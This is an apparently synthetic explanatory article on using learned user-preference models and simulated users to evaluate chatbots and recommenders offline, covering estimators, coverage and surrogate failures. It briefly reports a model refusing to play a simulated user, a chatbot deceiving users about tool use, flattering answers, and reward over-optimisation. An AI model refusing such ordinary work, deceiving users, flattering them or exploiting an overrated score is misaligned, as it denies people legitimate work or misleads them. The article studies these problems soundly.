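# Learned models of user preference as offline simulators for evaluating AI systems

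## How a model can stand in for users

A learned model of user preference is a statistical model that predicts how people will react to what a computer system shows them, such as whether they will click on a link, approve of an answer, choose one reply over another, or give up and leave. Developers fit the model to records of past reactions. They can then test a new search engine, recommender system or chatbot on the model before anyone uses the new system. Researchers call this offline evaluation because it happens away from the live service, and they call the model a simulator when it stands in for users.

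Developers need a model to stand in for users because a chatbot's logs only contain reactions to answers it actually gave. A company may have millions of conversations, many rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but if a developer builds a version that answers more briefly, the logs don't show how users would react to the shorter answers.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its output in a given context, so two versions of a chatbot are two policies. The *logging policy* is the one that was running when the company collected its data, and the *candidate policy* is the new one whose effect on users the developer wants to predict. *Counterfactual evaluation* means estimating how users would have reacted if a different policy had served them. *ConvApparel* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users of conversational recommenders, explicitly tests whether they can predict how a population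 would react to a system that behaves differently from the one used to collect the training data.

The most direct way to compare two versions of a system is a *live A/B test*, which assigns real users at random to each version and compares their behaviour. Companies rely on these tests because they measure that behaviour directly. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating User Feedback for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations*, write that a test takes several weeks, on top of the engineering work of installing the new system, and that users often get worse service while a poorly trained version is running. Balog and Zhai (2023), in the textbook *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, add that nobody can reproduce such a test, so each new version needs a new comparison with new user behaviour. Recruiting people for a controlled study allows closer observation,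 but it costs money, and participants tire or learn, so each round needs new ones. A team with thirty variants of a system and one stream of users cannot test them all in these ways.

A model can score all thirty candidates quickly, but it must extrapolate beyond its training data to do so. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which developers later use it. The shift is expected here because a candidate worth testing behaves differently from the logging policy. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Virtual-Taobao*, with a simulator of customers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The simulator matched the real site more closely when the new ranking policy stayed near the historical one, but they remark that a similar policy brings little improvement.

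### Scoring outputs and producing behaviour

A *preference model* learns from user reactions or choices to give an output a score. Write s for the score of an output in a particular context, such as the conversation so far. When the logs hold yes/no reactions, the model turns the score into a probability of a positive reaction:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 means even odds, and a large positive score means near-certain approval. Training adjusts the model so as to make the *logistic loss* small across all the records:

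loss = −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

Here r is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The loss is close to zero when the model assigned a high probability to the user's rating, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Many datasets instead record a choice between two answers to the same question. The Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a user prefers output A to output B:

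P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.7, the gap is 0.8 and the probability that the user prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. The training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the user's choice. Here the loss is 0.37 if the user chose A and 1.17 if the user chose B.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A developer can therefore tell which answer people would prefer, and at what odds, but not whether they would be satisfied with either. Scores can also be higher for one question than for another for no good reason, because no training pair compares answers to different questions. It is therefore safer to calculate the difference for each question and average those differences than to compare raw scores from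 different sets of questions.

*Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) models a user who sees a page of items and clicks on one or none. The probability of a click on item i is e^(r_i) divided by the sum of e^(r_j) over everything on the page, where r is an item's reward to the user and "no click" counts as one more item. This generalizes the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. It describes a user who picks the item with the highest reward after a random amount is added to each reward, so less attractive items still get some clicks.

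A *simulated user* produces the user's next action, such as a click, message or exit, and sometimes a rating as well. Balog and Zhai define it as a function from a state to an action, where the state includes the user's task, the system, facts about the user and the interaction history. When the only possible actions are clicking and not clicking, a simulated user is hard to distinguish from a preference model. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is close to this case, since it uses the probability that a user likes an item given their past likes and dislikes. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user writes a hidden evaluation of each answer, including a rating, before its next message, so one model supplies both the behaviour and the score.

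A simulated user's reply becomes part of the next context, so simulation can reveal effects that scoring a single answer would miss, such as when a vague answer means the user has to ask three more questions. But *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommender systems built on language-model agents, warns that small errors in simulated responses can also compound over time and produce misleading conclusions about long-term welfare.

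### The evaluation loop

An offline evaluation begins with a sample of contexts from the logs, say 10,000 points at which a user had just asked something. The sample should be random if the aim is to predict the average reaction, since a hand-picked set of hard questions would only measure performance on those questions. The candidate generates a new output for each context, the preference model scores the outputs, and the developer averages the scores. The developer then does the same for the current system. If the average predicted approval is 0.74 for the candidate and 0.71 for the current system, the model predicts that switching to the candidate would raise approval by three percentage points.

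Both figures need to come from the model, even though the developer already knows how users reacted to the current system. If the model scores every system two points too high, comparing the candidate's 0.74 with the real figure for the current system would favour the candidate by two points. Scoring both systems with the model cancels that error, but not an error that favours only one of them. If the model overrates long answers and the candidate writes longer ones, the candidate will look better than it is, and a larger sample of contexts will not help.

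Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe most of this loop as OpenAI has run it on ChatGPT traffic. They remove identifying details from recent conversations, sample user turns uniformly, and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. A separate language model labels the answers using fixed instructions for each type of fault, and the share of faulty answers becomes the forecast. After release, they label real traffic in the same way to measure how close the forecast was. The labels cover misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, but not user satisfaction. To predict approval, a developer would replace the labeller with a preference model and keep the other steps.

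That procedure stops after one answer, and in a longer interaction the log soon stops being usable. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that a recorded session does not show what the user should say once the system has answered differently. They therefore replay each session with a simulated user. From the recording they extract a profile of what the user wanted made, under which constraints, how the user wrote and when the user would stop. The new system receives the original opening request and files. A language model then plays the user, based on the profile, the new conversation and the work produced so far. It asks for changes or ends the session, up to a limit of 30 user turns. The developer can then score whole sessions and average the scores as before.

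### Ranking, searching and training

Developers put these models to three uses, which differ in how much has to go right.

Ranking a few finished candidates is the least demanding use. The model's absolute scores can be wrong as long as the order is right, so Balog and Zhai argue that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful. Their evidence comes from test collections, which they regard as simple simulated users. A test collection is a fixed set of queries with human judgments of which documents are relevant, and researchers have long used such collections to compare search engines. The judgments are almost always incomplete, yet the conclusions about which search engine is better tend to hold.

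Their book also reports that some systems that did better on test collections brought no improvement when real users worked with them. In 2006, Turpin and Scholer found no significant relation between a standard measure of search quality and users' success at one kind of task. In 2008, Smith and Kantor found that people using a deliberately degraded search engine could do as well as others because they changed how they searched. A simulator that omits such adaptation can get even the ranking of systems wrong. A correct ranking also doesn't prove that a simulated user behaves like a real one. Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators, and the one that best recovered a reference ranking of systems was not the one that most resembled the users.

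Searching for failures is harder, because an accurate average does little to help the developer find the contexts in which a candidate goes wrong, such as conversations with a confused or hostile user. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Controllable User Simulation* that logged data often fail to cover rare scenarios, which is one reason developers want simulated users whose behaviour they can steer. The model therefore has to be right about kinds of people for whom it has few examples. A person can check each failure the simulation finds, so a false alarm only wastes time, but nobody checks the failures it misses.

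Training a system on the score relies on the model more than any other use does. A preference model used this way is called a *reward model*. An algorithm generates outputs, scores them and keeps adjusting the system towards whatever scores well. If the model overrates some kind of output, the algorithm will tend to find it. *Over-optimisation* means raising the score so far that users' actual preference for the outputs levels off or falls. The same problem can occur with simulated users. Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could easily arrive at policies that did well in Virtual Taobao but poorly on the real site, so they constrained the policy's actions to reduce the effect. Choosing the best of five finished candidates also optimises for the score, but far more weakly.

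### Origins

By the 1990s, researchers were using simulated users in their work on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for booking flights. They wanted these systems to learn by trial and error, but recorded dialogues could not supply enough trials. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) reports that collections typically held about a thousand annotated dialogues, while one project had 10^87 possible dialogue states. The survey traces the statistical approach to Eckert and colleagues in 1997, whose simulated user chose each action based only on the system's last one. Each reply made sense on its own, but the replies were often inconsistent with each other. For example, the simulated user might give New York as both the departure city and the destination. Later designs, described in *Neural Approaches to Conversational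 AI* (2018), gave the simulated user a goal and a running agenda of things still to say. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) replaced the agenda with a neural network that took in the entire dialogue history.

Learned simulators spread to recommender systems around 2019, often with adversarial training, in which two networks learn by competing. In Chen and colleagues' version, one network imitates a user's clicks while the other learns a reward function that separates real clicks from imitated ones. They prove that, in their main setting, this training is equivalent to ordinary fitting of the click formula given above. Zhao and colleagues used 272,250 sessions from an online shop to train one network to propose items as the old recommender would, and another to tell real records from generated ones and predict whether the user would skip, click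 or buy. On music data, Chen and colleagues' model ranked the item the user chose first 24.1 per cent of the time, against 10.2 per cent for a standard decision-tree method, but on one set of shopping data the decision-tree method did better, at 60.8 per cent against 52.9. They had no access to live users, so they tested their recommendation policies on a second learned user model. Shi and colleagues tested theirs on live users, and report that a policy trained in Virtual Taobao raised revenue by more than 2 per cent over conventional supervised learning. Reward models for language models have a separate origin. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind fitted a model to people's choices between pairs of short video clips and used its score to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. By 2022 OpenAI was using the same method, with the Bradley–Terry loss, to train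 GPT-3 to follow instructions.

Language models changed both the systems being tested and the models that stand in for users. A shop recommends items from a catalogue, so its logs already hold reactions to many of the items a candidate policy will show. Chatbots seldom write the same answer twice, so looking up reactions in the logs does not work, and a model has to judge text that no user has read.

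A user simulator no longer needs a platform's own logs or a fixed menu of actions. *SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to invent people, each with an age, a job, a hobby and tastes in film, and then to rate recommended films from 1 to 10 as those people would. A developer can do this for a product that has no users yet, although the invented people may not closely match real ones. Zhang and colleagues object to the computation needed to call a language model for every reaction and to the risk of false inferences. They use one only to extract keywords about each item, which models that need less computation then compare with the user's history.

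General-purpose models can now also play the user while other systems are trained or tested, and the choice of model can determine the result. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users for AI agents to practice with. It reports that the same untrained agent scored 57.5 on a persuasion task with GPT-5.6 as the user and zero with Claude Opus 5, because Opus 5 refused to play the user.

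## Estimating the value of outputs no user saw

Suppose people ask a chatbot for feedback on their writing, and it can answer plainly or flatteringly. The logging policy gives plain answers 90 per cent of the time and flattering ones 10 per cent. Plain answers satisfy 60 per cent of users and flattering answers 50 per cent. The candidate policy gives flattering answers 80 per cent of the time.

A policy's *value* is the average satisfaction its answers would produce. For the candidate that is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.52, and for the current system it is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59. The developer should keep the current system, but does not know the two satisfaction rates and has only the logs and a preference model. The model correctly predicts 0.60 for plain answers but 0.70 instead of 0.50 for flattering ones, perhaps because it learned mostly from plain answers, and users were more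 often satisfied with the friendlier ones.

Three standard methods estimate the candidate's value from this material. The direct method uses the preference model, inverse propensity scoring uses the logged reactions, and doubly robust estimation uses both.

### The direct method

Write π(a|x) for the probability that the candidate gives answer a in context x, and m(x, a) for the model's predicted satisfaction. With n logged contexts, the *direct method* estimates the candidate's value as

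V_DM = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|x_i) m(x_i, a)

The inner sum runs over every possible answer. It is easy to compute when there are only two, but a chatbot can write too many different texts to enumerate, so in practice developers run the ordinary offline evaluation loop and average the preference model's predictions for answers the candidate generates.

In the example, the direct method gives 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.68 for the candidate and 0.61 for the current system. The developer therefore expects a seven-point gain, but the change would actually cause a seven-point loss.

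The size of the error follows from a subtraction. Let q(x, a) be the true average satisfaction with answer a in context x. The candidate's true value is the average of Σ_a π(a|x) q(x, a) over contexts, and the direct method replaces q with m. The difference is

bias = average over x of Σ_a π(a|x) [m(x, a) − q(x, a)]

The bias is the model's average prediction error on the candidate's own answers. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. The formula does not include the number of logs, so scoring more contexts does not reduce the bias.

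Developers usually check a preference model on held-out logged answers, which come from the logging policy. The average error on these answers is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. The model's average logistic loss is 0.684, close to the best possible loss of 0.675, so it looks nearly perfect. If the logging policy had flattered only 1 per cent of the time, the average error on the logs would have been 0.002, but the bias for the candidate would still have been 0.16. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, attribute the problem to fitting the model without knowledge of the candidate, which means it may be accurate mainly on answers the candidate never gives.

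Accuracy on the logs limits the bias if no answer is much more common under the candidate than under the logging policy. In the example, the candidate gives flattering answers eight times as often as the logging policy, so its bias can be at most eight times the average absolute error on the logs, or 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, and the actual bias equals that limit. Accuracy on the logs doesn't limit the bias from answers the logging policy never gives, because there is no finite ratio by which to multiply the error.

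### Reweighting the logged reactions

*Inverse propensity scoring* does without a preference model. The *propensity* of a logged answer is the probability with which the logging policy chose it, written π₀(a|x). If r_i is the user's reaction in log i, the estimate is

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ_i w_i r_i, where w_i = π(a_i|x_i) / π₀(a_i|x_i)

Pollsters similarly count each young person's reply several times when few young people answer a survey. In the example, a flattering answer gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and a plain one gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. A thousand logs should contain about 900 plain answers, 540 of them satisfactory, and 100 flattering ones, 50 of them satisfactory. The weighted total of satisfactory answers is 540 × (0.2 / 0.9) + 50 × 8 = 520. Dividing by the 1,000 logs gives an estimate of 0.52.

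The method is right on average because the logging policy produces an answer with probability π₀, and multiplying by π/π₀ leaves π, the candidate's own probability. But the estimate from any one set of logs can be far off. About 400 of the 520 points come from about 50 satisfied users who each count eight times, so a few more or fewer of them would change the result substantially. With 1,000 logs, the standard error is about 0.054, too large to distinguish the candidate's estimated 0.52 from the current system's 0.59 with any confidence. With 10,000 logs, it falls to about 0.017.

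A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of logs when all the weights are equal. Here it is about 155 out of 1,000.

### Combining the two

*Doubly robust estimation* starts from the direct method and uses the logs to correct it:

V_DR = V_DM + (1/n) Σ_i w_i [r_i − m(x_i, a_i)]

The correction is the average gap between what users did and what the model predicted, weighted as before. The model predicted that 70 of the 100 users who received flattery would be satisfied, but 50 were. That gap of −0.20 applies to a tenth of the logs and has a weight of 8, so the correction is 0.1 × 8 × −0.20 = −0.16. The estimate becomes 0.68 − 0.16 = 0.52.

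| Method | Average estimate (truth: 0.52) | Standard error, 1,000 logs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, one generated answer per context | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| Doubly robust | 0.52 | 0.043 |

The doubly robust estimate varies less than the plain reweighted estimate because the large weights multiply prediction errors, which tend to be smaller than the reactions. A better model would help only a little. Even if it predicted each user's probability of being satisfied perfectly, the standard error would be about 0.040, because nobody can predict exactly which users will be satisfied and only about 100 of them saw a flattering answer.

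The method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. When both are wrong, its bias depends on the product of their errors. Suppose the logging software records a 12 per cent chance of flattery when the real chance was 10 per cent. Reweighting then gives 0.456 on average, which is 0.064 too low, while the doubly robust method gives 0.547, which is 0.027 too high. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) derives the general formula and notes that none of the three methods is always best.

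### Tests where the true value was available

Comparing the estimators' accuracy requires knowing the true value they are trying to estimate. In 2011, Dudík and colleagues did this with nine public classification datasets, each with 214 to 20,000 examples and 4 to 26 possible labels. They trained a classifier on half of each dataset and treated it as the candidate policy, with the choice of a label as its action. They used the correct labels for the other half to calculate the classifier's true error rate. They then turned that half into logs by picking one label at random for each example and revealing only whether that label was right. They repeated this step 500 times and estimated the error rate from each set of logs.

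The direct method's average error was between 0.063 and 0.281, depending on the dataset, while that of the other two methods never exceeded 0.007. On the largest dataset, images of letters, the typical error of a single estimate (root mean squared error) was 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for reweighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust method. Reweighting did worse than the direct method on the two smallest datasets. On the one with 214 examples, its typical error was 0.194, against 0.147 for the direct method and 0.142 for the doubly robust method. The prediction model was a simple linear model that fitted the data badly, so a modern preference model may be less biased. The setting also favoured reweighting, because there were few actions, all were equally likely in the logs, and the propensities were known exactly.

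Their other test used records of 3,854,689 browser cookies from a web portal, which averaged 23.8 visits each. They drew skewed samples of between 0.01 and 5 per cent of the records and tried to recover that average. The doubly robust method's typical error was, on average, 13.6 per cent smaller than that of reweighting.

The 2014 paper adds a test on real search traffic from July 2011. For a small share of visits, a search engine chose at random whether to put a web link, a news item or film information first, and recorded the approximate probability of each choice. The reward was 1 for a click on the first result, −1 for a click further down and 0 otherwise. Dudík and colleagues fitted a model to a million of these records, then used another 200,000, in ten equal parts, to estimate the value of the logging policy. They could check these estimates against the rewards the policy had earned.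 Reweighting came within 1 per cent of the true value and the doubly robust method within 3 per cent. The direct method was 21 per cent too high, yet its estimates varied least across the ten parts, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent against about 4 for the others. A developer who chose the method with the most consistent estimates would have chosen the least accurate one. This error was easy to catch because it occurred on the logging policy, where predictions can be compared with real reactions. In the flattery example, the same check would find an error of only two points.

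### Coverage

Reweighting can only use answers that the logs contain. The usual condition is that, in each context, the logging policy must have had a non-zero chance of choosing every action the candidate might choose. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls this full support, and it is also often called coverage or overlap.

If the logging policy in the example had never flattered, reweighting would give 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 on average. The 80 per cent of the candidate's answers that flatter would contribute nothing, as though they had all failed. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the bias always equals the reward missed in this way, here 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, and that more data does not reduce it. The error can also favour the candidate. If rewards run from −1 to 0, missing actions count as 0, the best possible outcome. Sachdeva and colleagues show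 that an algorithm choosing among policies can then pick one worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, even with unlimited logs. The doubly robust method does no better than the model here, because the logs contain no flattering answers to correct it with, and the estimate stays at 0.68.

"Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support" compares three ways to handle actions missing from the logs: forbidding them, predicting their value with a model, and considering only policies that rarely choose them. The third was especially effective. Its drawback for a developer is that it rules out the candidates that differ most from the current system, which may be the ones worth building.

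Another option is to collect better logs. If the chatbot flattered half of its users at random, the standard error of reweighting would fall from 0.054 to 0.020, but average satisfaction would drop from 0.59 to 0.55 in the meantime. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies this trade-off. In one simulation with 10,000 items, the candidate recommended the ten best. One logging policy spread its choices over the ten items that noisy estimates ranked highest. With 1,000 observations, it matched the accuracy of 100,000 observations from uniformly random choices. This worked because the developer could roughly guess what the candidate would recommend. The paper also proves that uniform randomisation gives the smallest worst-case error when the developer knows nothing about the candidate or the rewards.

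### Why reweighting breaks down for long text

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight in inverse propensity scoring is therefore also a product, so small differences between two models on each token can become a large difference over a whole answer. If every token of a 200-token answer is 1.02 times as probable under the candidate as under the logging policy, the answer's weight is 1.02^200, or about 52. If every token is 0.98 times as probable, the weight is about 0.018.

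The variance grows in the same way. If the ratio for each token varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average squared weight over 200 tokens is 1.04^200, or about 2,550. A million logged answers then have an effective sample size of roughly 390. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with text from an earlier version of the model, describes the same exponential growth and calls naive reweighting of whole answers impractical. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, had already found this growth for any sequence of decisions, so the problem is worse for conversations of many turns. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, show that coverage suffers too, because the logging policy's chance of producing the kind of answer a different candidate would typically write can shrink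 exponentially with length.

Even the recorded probabilities may be slightly wrong. Developers often use one piece of software to serve a model to users and another to train it. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the model's parameters are identical, because they carry out and round the arithmetic differently. These discrepancies multiply over a long answer.

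One way around the problem is to treat the most frequent answers to each question as the only options. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) suggest this in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, which also writes out all three estimators for human rankings of a language model's answers. Their main simulations use seven answers per question. The approach suits short factual questions better than requests for an essay, where two answers are seldom the same.

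Candidates that use *best-of-N* sampling avoid the problem. The current model writes N answers, and the system sends the user the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the weight of a logged answer then depends only on its rank. If a fraction F of the model's answers to the same question would score lower, the weight is about N × F^(N−1). With N = 8, the best possible answer gets a weight of 8 and a median one gets 0.06, regardless of length. To estimate F, the developer generates more answers to the question and counts how many score lower.

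Schweisthal and colleagues tested the three estimators in a simulation with a deliberately inaccurate reward model. At N = 256, the direct method was off by 0.369 on average, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals, only 0.004 wide, never contained the true value. The doubly robust method was off by 0.003, and 94 per cent of its intervals contained the true value, but they were 0.455 wide. Wide intervals are expected at N = 256 because the effective sample size is less than 1 per cent of the logs, compared with about 23 per cent at N = 8. They also tested real language models on school mathematics problems, with a correct answer as the reward. The direct method remained biased even when the reward model ranked answers well, so a reward model that is good enough for choosing between answers may still give a poor estimate of how many are correct.

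No formula of this kind is available for most changes to a chatbot, such as a new model or a new writing style. The direct method still always produces a number, because it only needs the candidate to generate answers, and this is a large part of its appeal.

### Advertising logs without propensities

Many products never record propensities. In an advertising system, a ranking model proposes ads, and then auctions, filters and business rules determine which one the user sees, so it is hard to calculate how likely a given ad was to appear. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes how ranking models are evaluated at Meta under these conditions. The main approach is to keep the direct method but train its reward model for the candidates it will have to score.

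One method runs every candidate policy on the logged contexts and collects the ads it would have shown. It then trains a classifier to predict which policy produced each pairing of user and ad. If the classifier assigns a pairing a 60 per cent chance of coming from one candidate and 20 per cent from the logging policy, the pairing is about three times as common under that candidate. Each logged record's weight is the average of these ratios over all the candidates, with extreme values capped. A single reward model trained on the weighted records then predicts clicks for every candidate. The model still learns only from real clicks, but training penalizes its errors mostly on the kinds of ads the candidates would show.

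A simulator with 10,000 users and 1,000 ads provided the true value of each policy. Each of 350 trials used 70,000 logged records and compared up to six candidate policies. When the candidates differed most from the logging policy, the direct method picked the best one in 67 per cent of trials with an ordinary reward model and 81 per cent with the weighted model. Weighting also reduced the method's average error in estimating a policy's value from 7.2 to 2.7 per cent. Adding a doubly robust correction, with weights from the same classifier, raised the success rate to 90 per cent and lowered the error to 1.7 per cent. When the policies were similar, the ordinary model already picked the best one in 96 per cent of trials.

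The results on real traffic were much less clear. Five candidates and the current policy had each served a share of users in a live A/B test. The researchers compared their estimates with the test's click rates on 50 random subsamples of the data. The weighted direct method picked the best candidate in 40 per cent of subsamples and the unweighted one in 36 per cent, a difference of two subsamples. The weighted doubly robust method picked it in 44 per cent, and guessing would have picked it in 20 per cent. The candidates were nearly tied. The estimated winner led the runner-up by 0.15 per cent on average, and the two changed places in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that this choice should be made with a live test.

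Reweighting alone estimated click rates on this traffic with an average error of about 4 per cent, compared with 12 to 14 per cent for the direct methods, but it picked the best candidate only 24 per cent of the time. The direct methods probably made about the same error for every candidate, which has little effect on a ranking.

The paper also proves a limit on the error of the direct method. The proof divides a candidate's pairings by how likely the logging policy was to produce them. Where that probability is at least a threshold τ, the reward model's error is at most 1/τ times its error on the logs, similar to the factor of eight in the flattery example. Below the threshold, the proof assumes the prediction could be completely wrong. The share of a candidate's pairings below the threshold is its *cold-start mass*. With enough data and a good enough model, every other term in the limit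 shrinks towards zero, but the cold-start mass remains. The value lost by choosing the wrong candidate is then at most twice the largest cold-start mass, so the researchers propose trusting the offline result when this limit is acceptably small and running an A/B test otherwise.

The rule is very conservative. In the simulated trials with the least overlap, the cold-start mass averaged 43 per cent at τ = 0.1, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.86 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted direct method lost only 0.0014 on average. A small cold-start mass is therefore good evidence that a model has relevant data to support its answer, but a large one does not mean that the answer is wrong.

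### What theory can and cannot establish

Reweighting recovers the candidate's true value on average if the propensities are correct and three conditions hold. The first is coverage, and the second is *unconfoundedness*, which means that nothing missing from the logs influenced both the choice of answer and the user's reaction. For example, if the old chatbot flattered mainly people who had already complained, and the logs omitted the complaints, flattery would look worse than it is. A developer can meet both conditions by choosing answers at random with known probabilities, as Douglas and colleagues recommend.

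The third condition, *consistency*, requires a user's reaction to depend only on the answer given in that context. Douglas and colleagues consider this reasonable for a single recommendation on a home page, but not for a feed with several items or a social network where users affect each other. The condition may well fail for the flattering chatbot. Under the old system, one answer in ten was flattering, and 50 per cent of users liked it. If four answers in five flatter, people may get tired of it, and then the 50 per cent figure no longer applies. Even perfect propensities and millions of logs would not reveal this, because no user in the logs was flattered that often.

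The direct method can work without coverage, but only if the model's errors on the candidate's answers average out to zero. Jiang and Li write that this kind of bias is "in general hard to quantify from data". For example, if the old chatbot never flattered anyone, its logs would look the same whether users would be satisfied with 50 per cent of flattering answers or 70 per cent. The candidate would be worth 0.52 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. The current system is at 0.60, so the right decision depends on which is true. To find out, the developer has to show some flattering answers to people.

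## Correcting the model's scores with human labels

A chatbot developer can cheaply generate 10,000 answers from an unreleased version without showing them to users, but having people judge them all is expensive. People can instead judge a small random sample of these answers. The developer can use their verdicts, or *labels*, to estimate how far off the preference model is on average, without needing old logs containing similar answers.

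### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this idea into a general method. Suppose the model scores N answers from the candidate, and people label a separate random sample of n answers, with N much larger than n. If y_i is the label on answer i, the estimate is

V_PP = (1/N) Σ_j m(x_j, a_j) − (1/n) Σ_i [m(x_i, a_i) − y_i]

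The first term is the direct method. The second subtracts the model's average error on the labelled answers. This is the doubly robust correction with every weight equal to 1, because the labelled answers come from the candidate itself. The developer therefore needs no propensities, and long answers cause no special difficulty.

In the flattery example, the direct method estimates the candidate's satisfaction rate at 0.68. Suppose the developer shows 200 of its answers to users, 160 of them flattering and 40 plain. The model predicts 136 satisfied users, but only 104 are satisfied. The mean error is (136 − 104)/200 = 0.16, so the corrected estimate is 0.68 − 0.16 = 0.52, which is the true value.

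The standard error is √(σ²_(m−y)/n + σ²_m/N), where σ²_(m−y) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_m the variance of its predictions. Here it is about 0.036, nearly all of it from the first term, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 0.59. This interval excludes the 0.68 the model predicted, but barely separates the candidate from the current system, which is at 0.59. The 200 new labels still give a more precise estimate than the 1,000 old logs, which gave a standard error of 0.043 with the doubly robust method, because only about 100 of those logs contained flattery.

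Averaging the 200 labels without the model gives 0.52 with a standard error of 0.035, which is slightly better. The model adds nothing here because it predicts 0.70 for every flattering answer, regardless of which users will be satisfied. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the predictions by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0 leaves out the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With the best weight and a very large N, n labels give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) labels would without the model, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 200 labels equivalent to 267, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them equivalent to about 1,050. Subtraction removes the bias however bad the model is, but how many labels the method saves depends on how well the model predicts individual reactions.

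Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026) measured that saving with simulated users in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*. They gave language models summaries of people's tastes in films, jokes, music and books, based on those people's histories, and had the models predict their ratings of other items. The predictions reduced by up to 30 per cent the number of people needed to find out which of two items had the higher average rating. For some books and music tracks, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true average less than 95 per cent of the time, because a few extreme values had too much influence.

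They also tried using only the simulation's prediction of which item was better. An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors in either direction. One of their versions requires about 1.78 in the predicted direction and 2.24 in the other, which keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5 per cent. This approach needed substantially fewer participants for films, where the predictions were accurate, but sometimes did worse than the ordinary test for jokes, where the predictions were noisy.

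Basic prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. It also requires that the developer did not train the model on those labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages.

### When a score can replace the outcome

A developer with thirty candidates could label 200 answers from each, but it would be cheaper to label one batch, learn how scores relate to satisfaction, and apply that relation to every candidate. Medical researchers take a similar shortcut when they measure a *surrogate*, something cheaper or quicker to observe than the outcome they care about. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives an example where a surrogate worked. US regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it affected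 blood glucose, and results two years later showed it also reduced cardiovascular deaths.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how the shortcut failed with a drug for irregular heartbeat. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug was approved because it made irregular heartbeats less common. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths. In 2007 the statisticians Chen, Geng and Jia named this kind of failure the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. With a preference model, the paradox occurs when the score correlates with satisfaction and a policy raises the score, but satisfaction falls.

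Suppose the answers in the flattery example vary in quality. Plain answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, equally often, and each score equals the share of users the answer satisfies. Flattering answers score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, also equally often, but the share of users each satisfies is 0.2 below its score. The averages are the same as before. In the logs, the correlation between score and satisfaction is 0.91, which would reassure most developers. Yet switching to the candidate raises the average score from 0.61 to 0.68 and lowers average satisfaction from 0.59 to 0.52.

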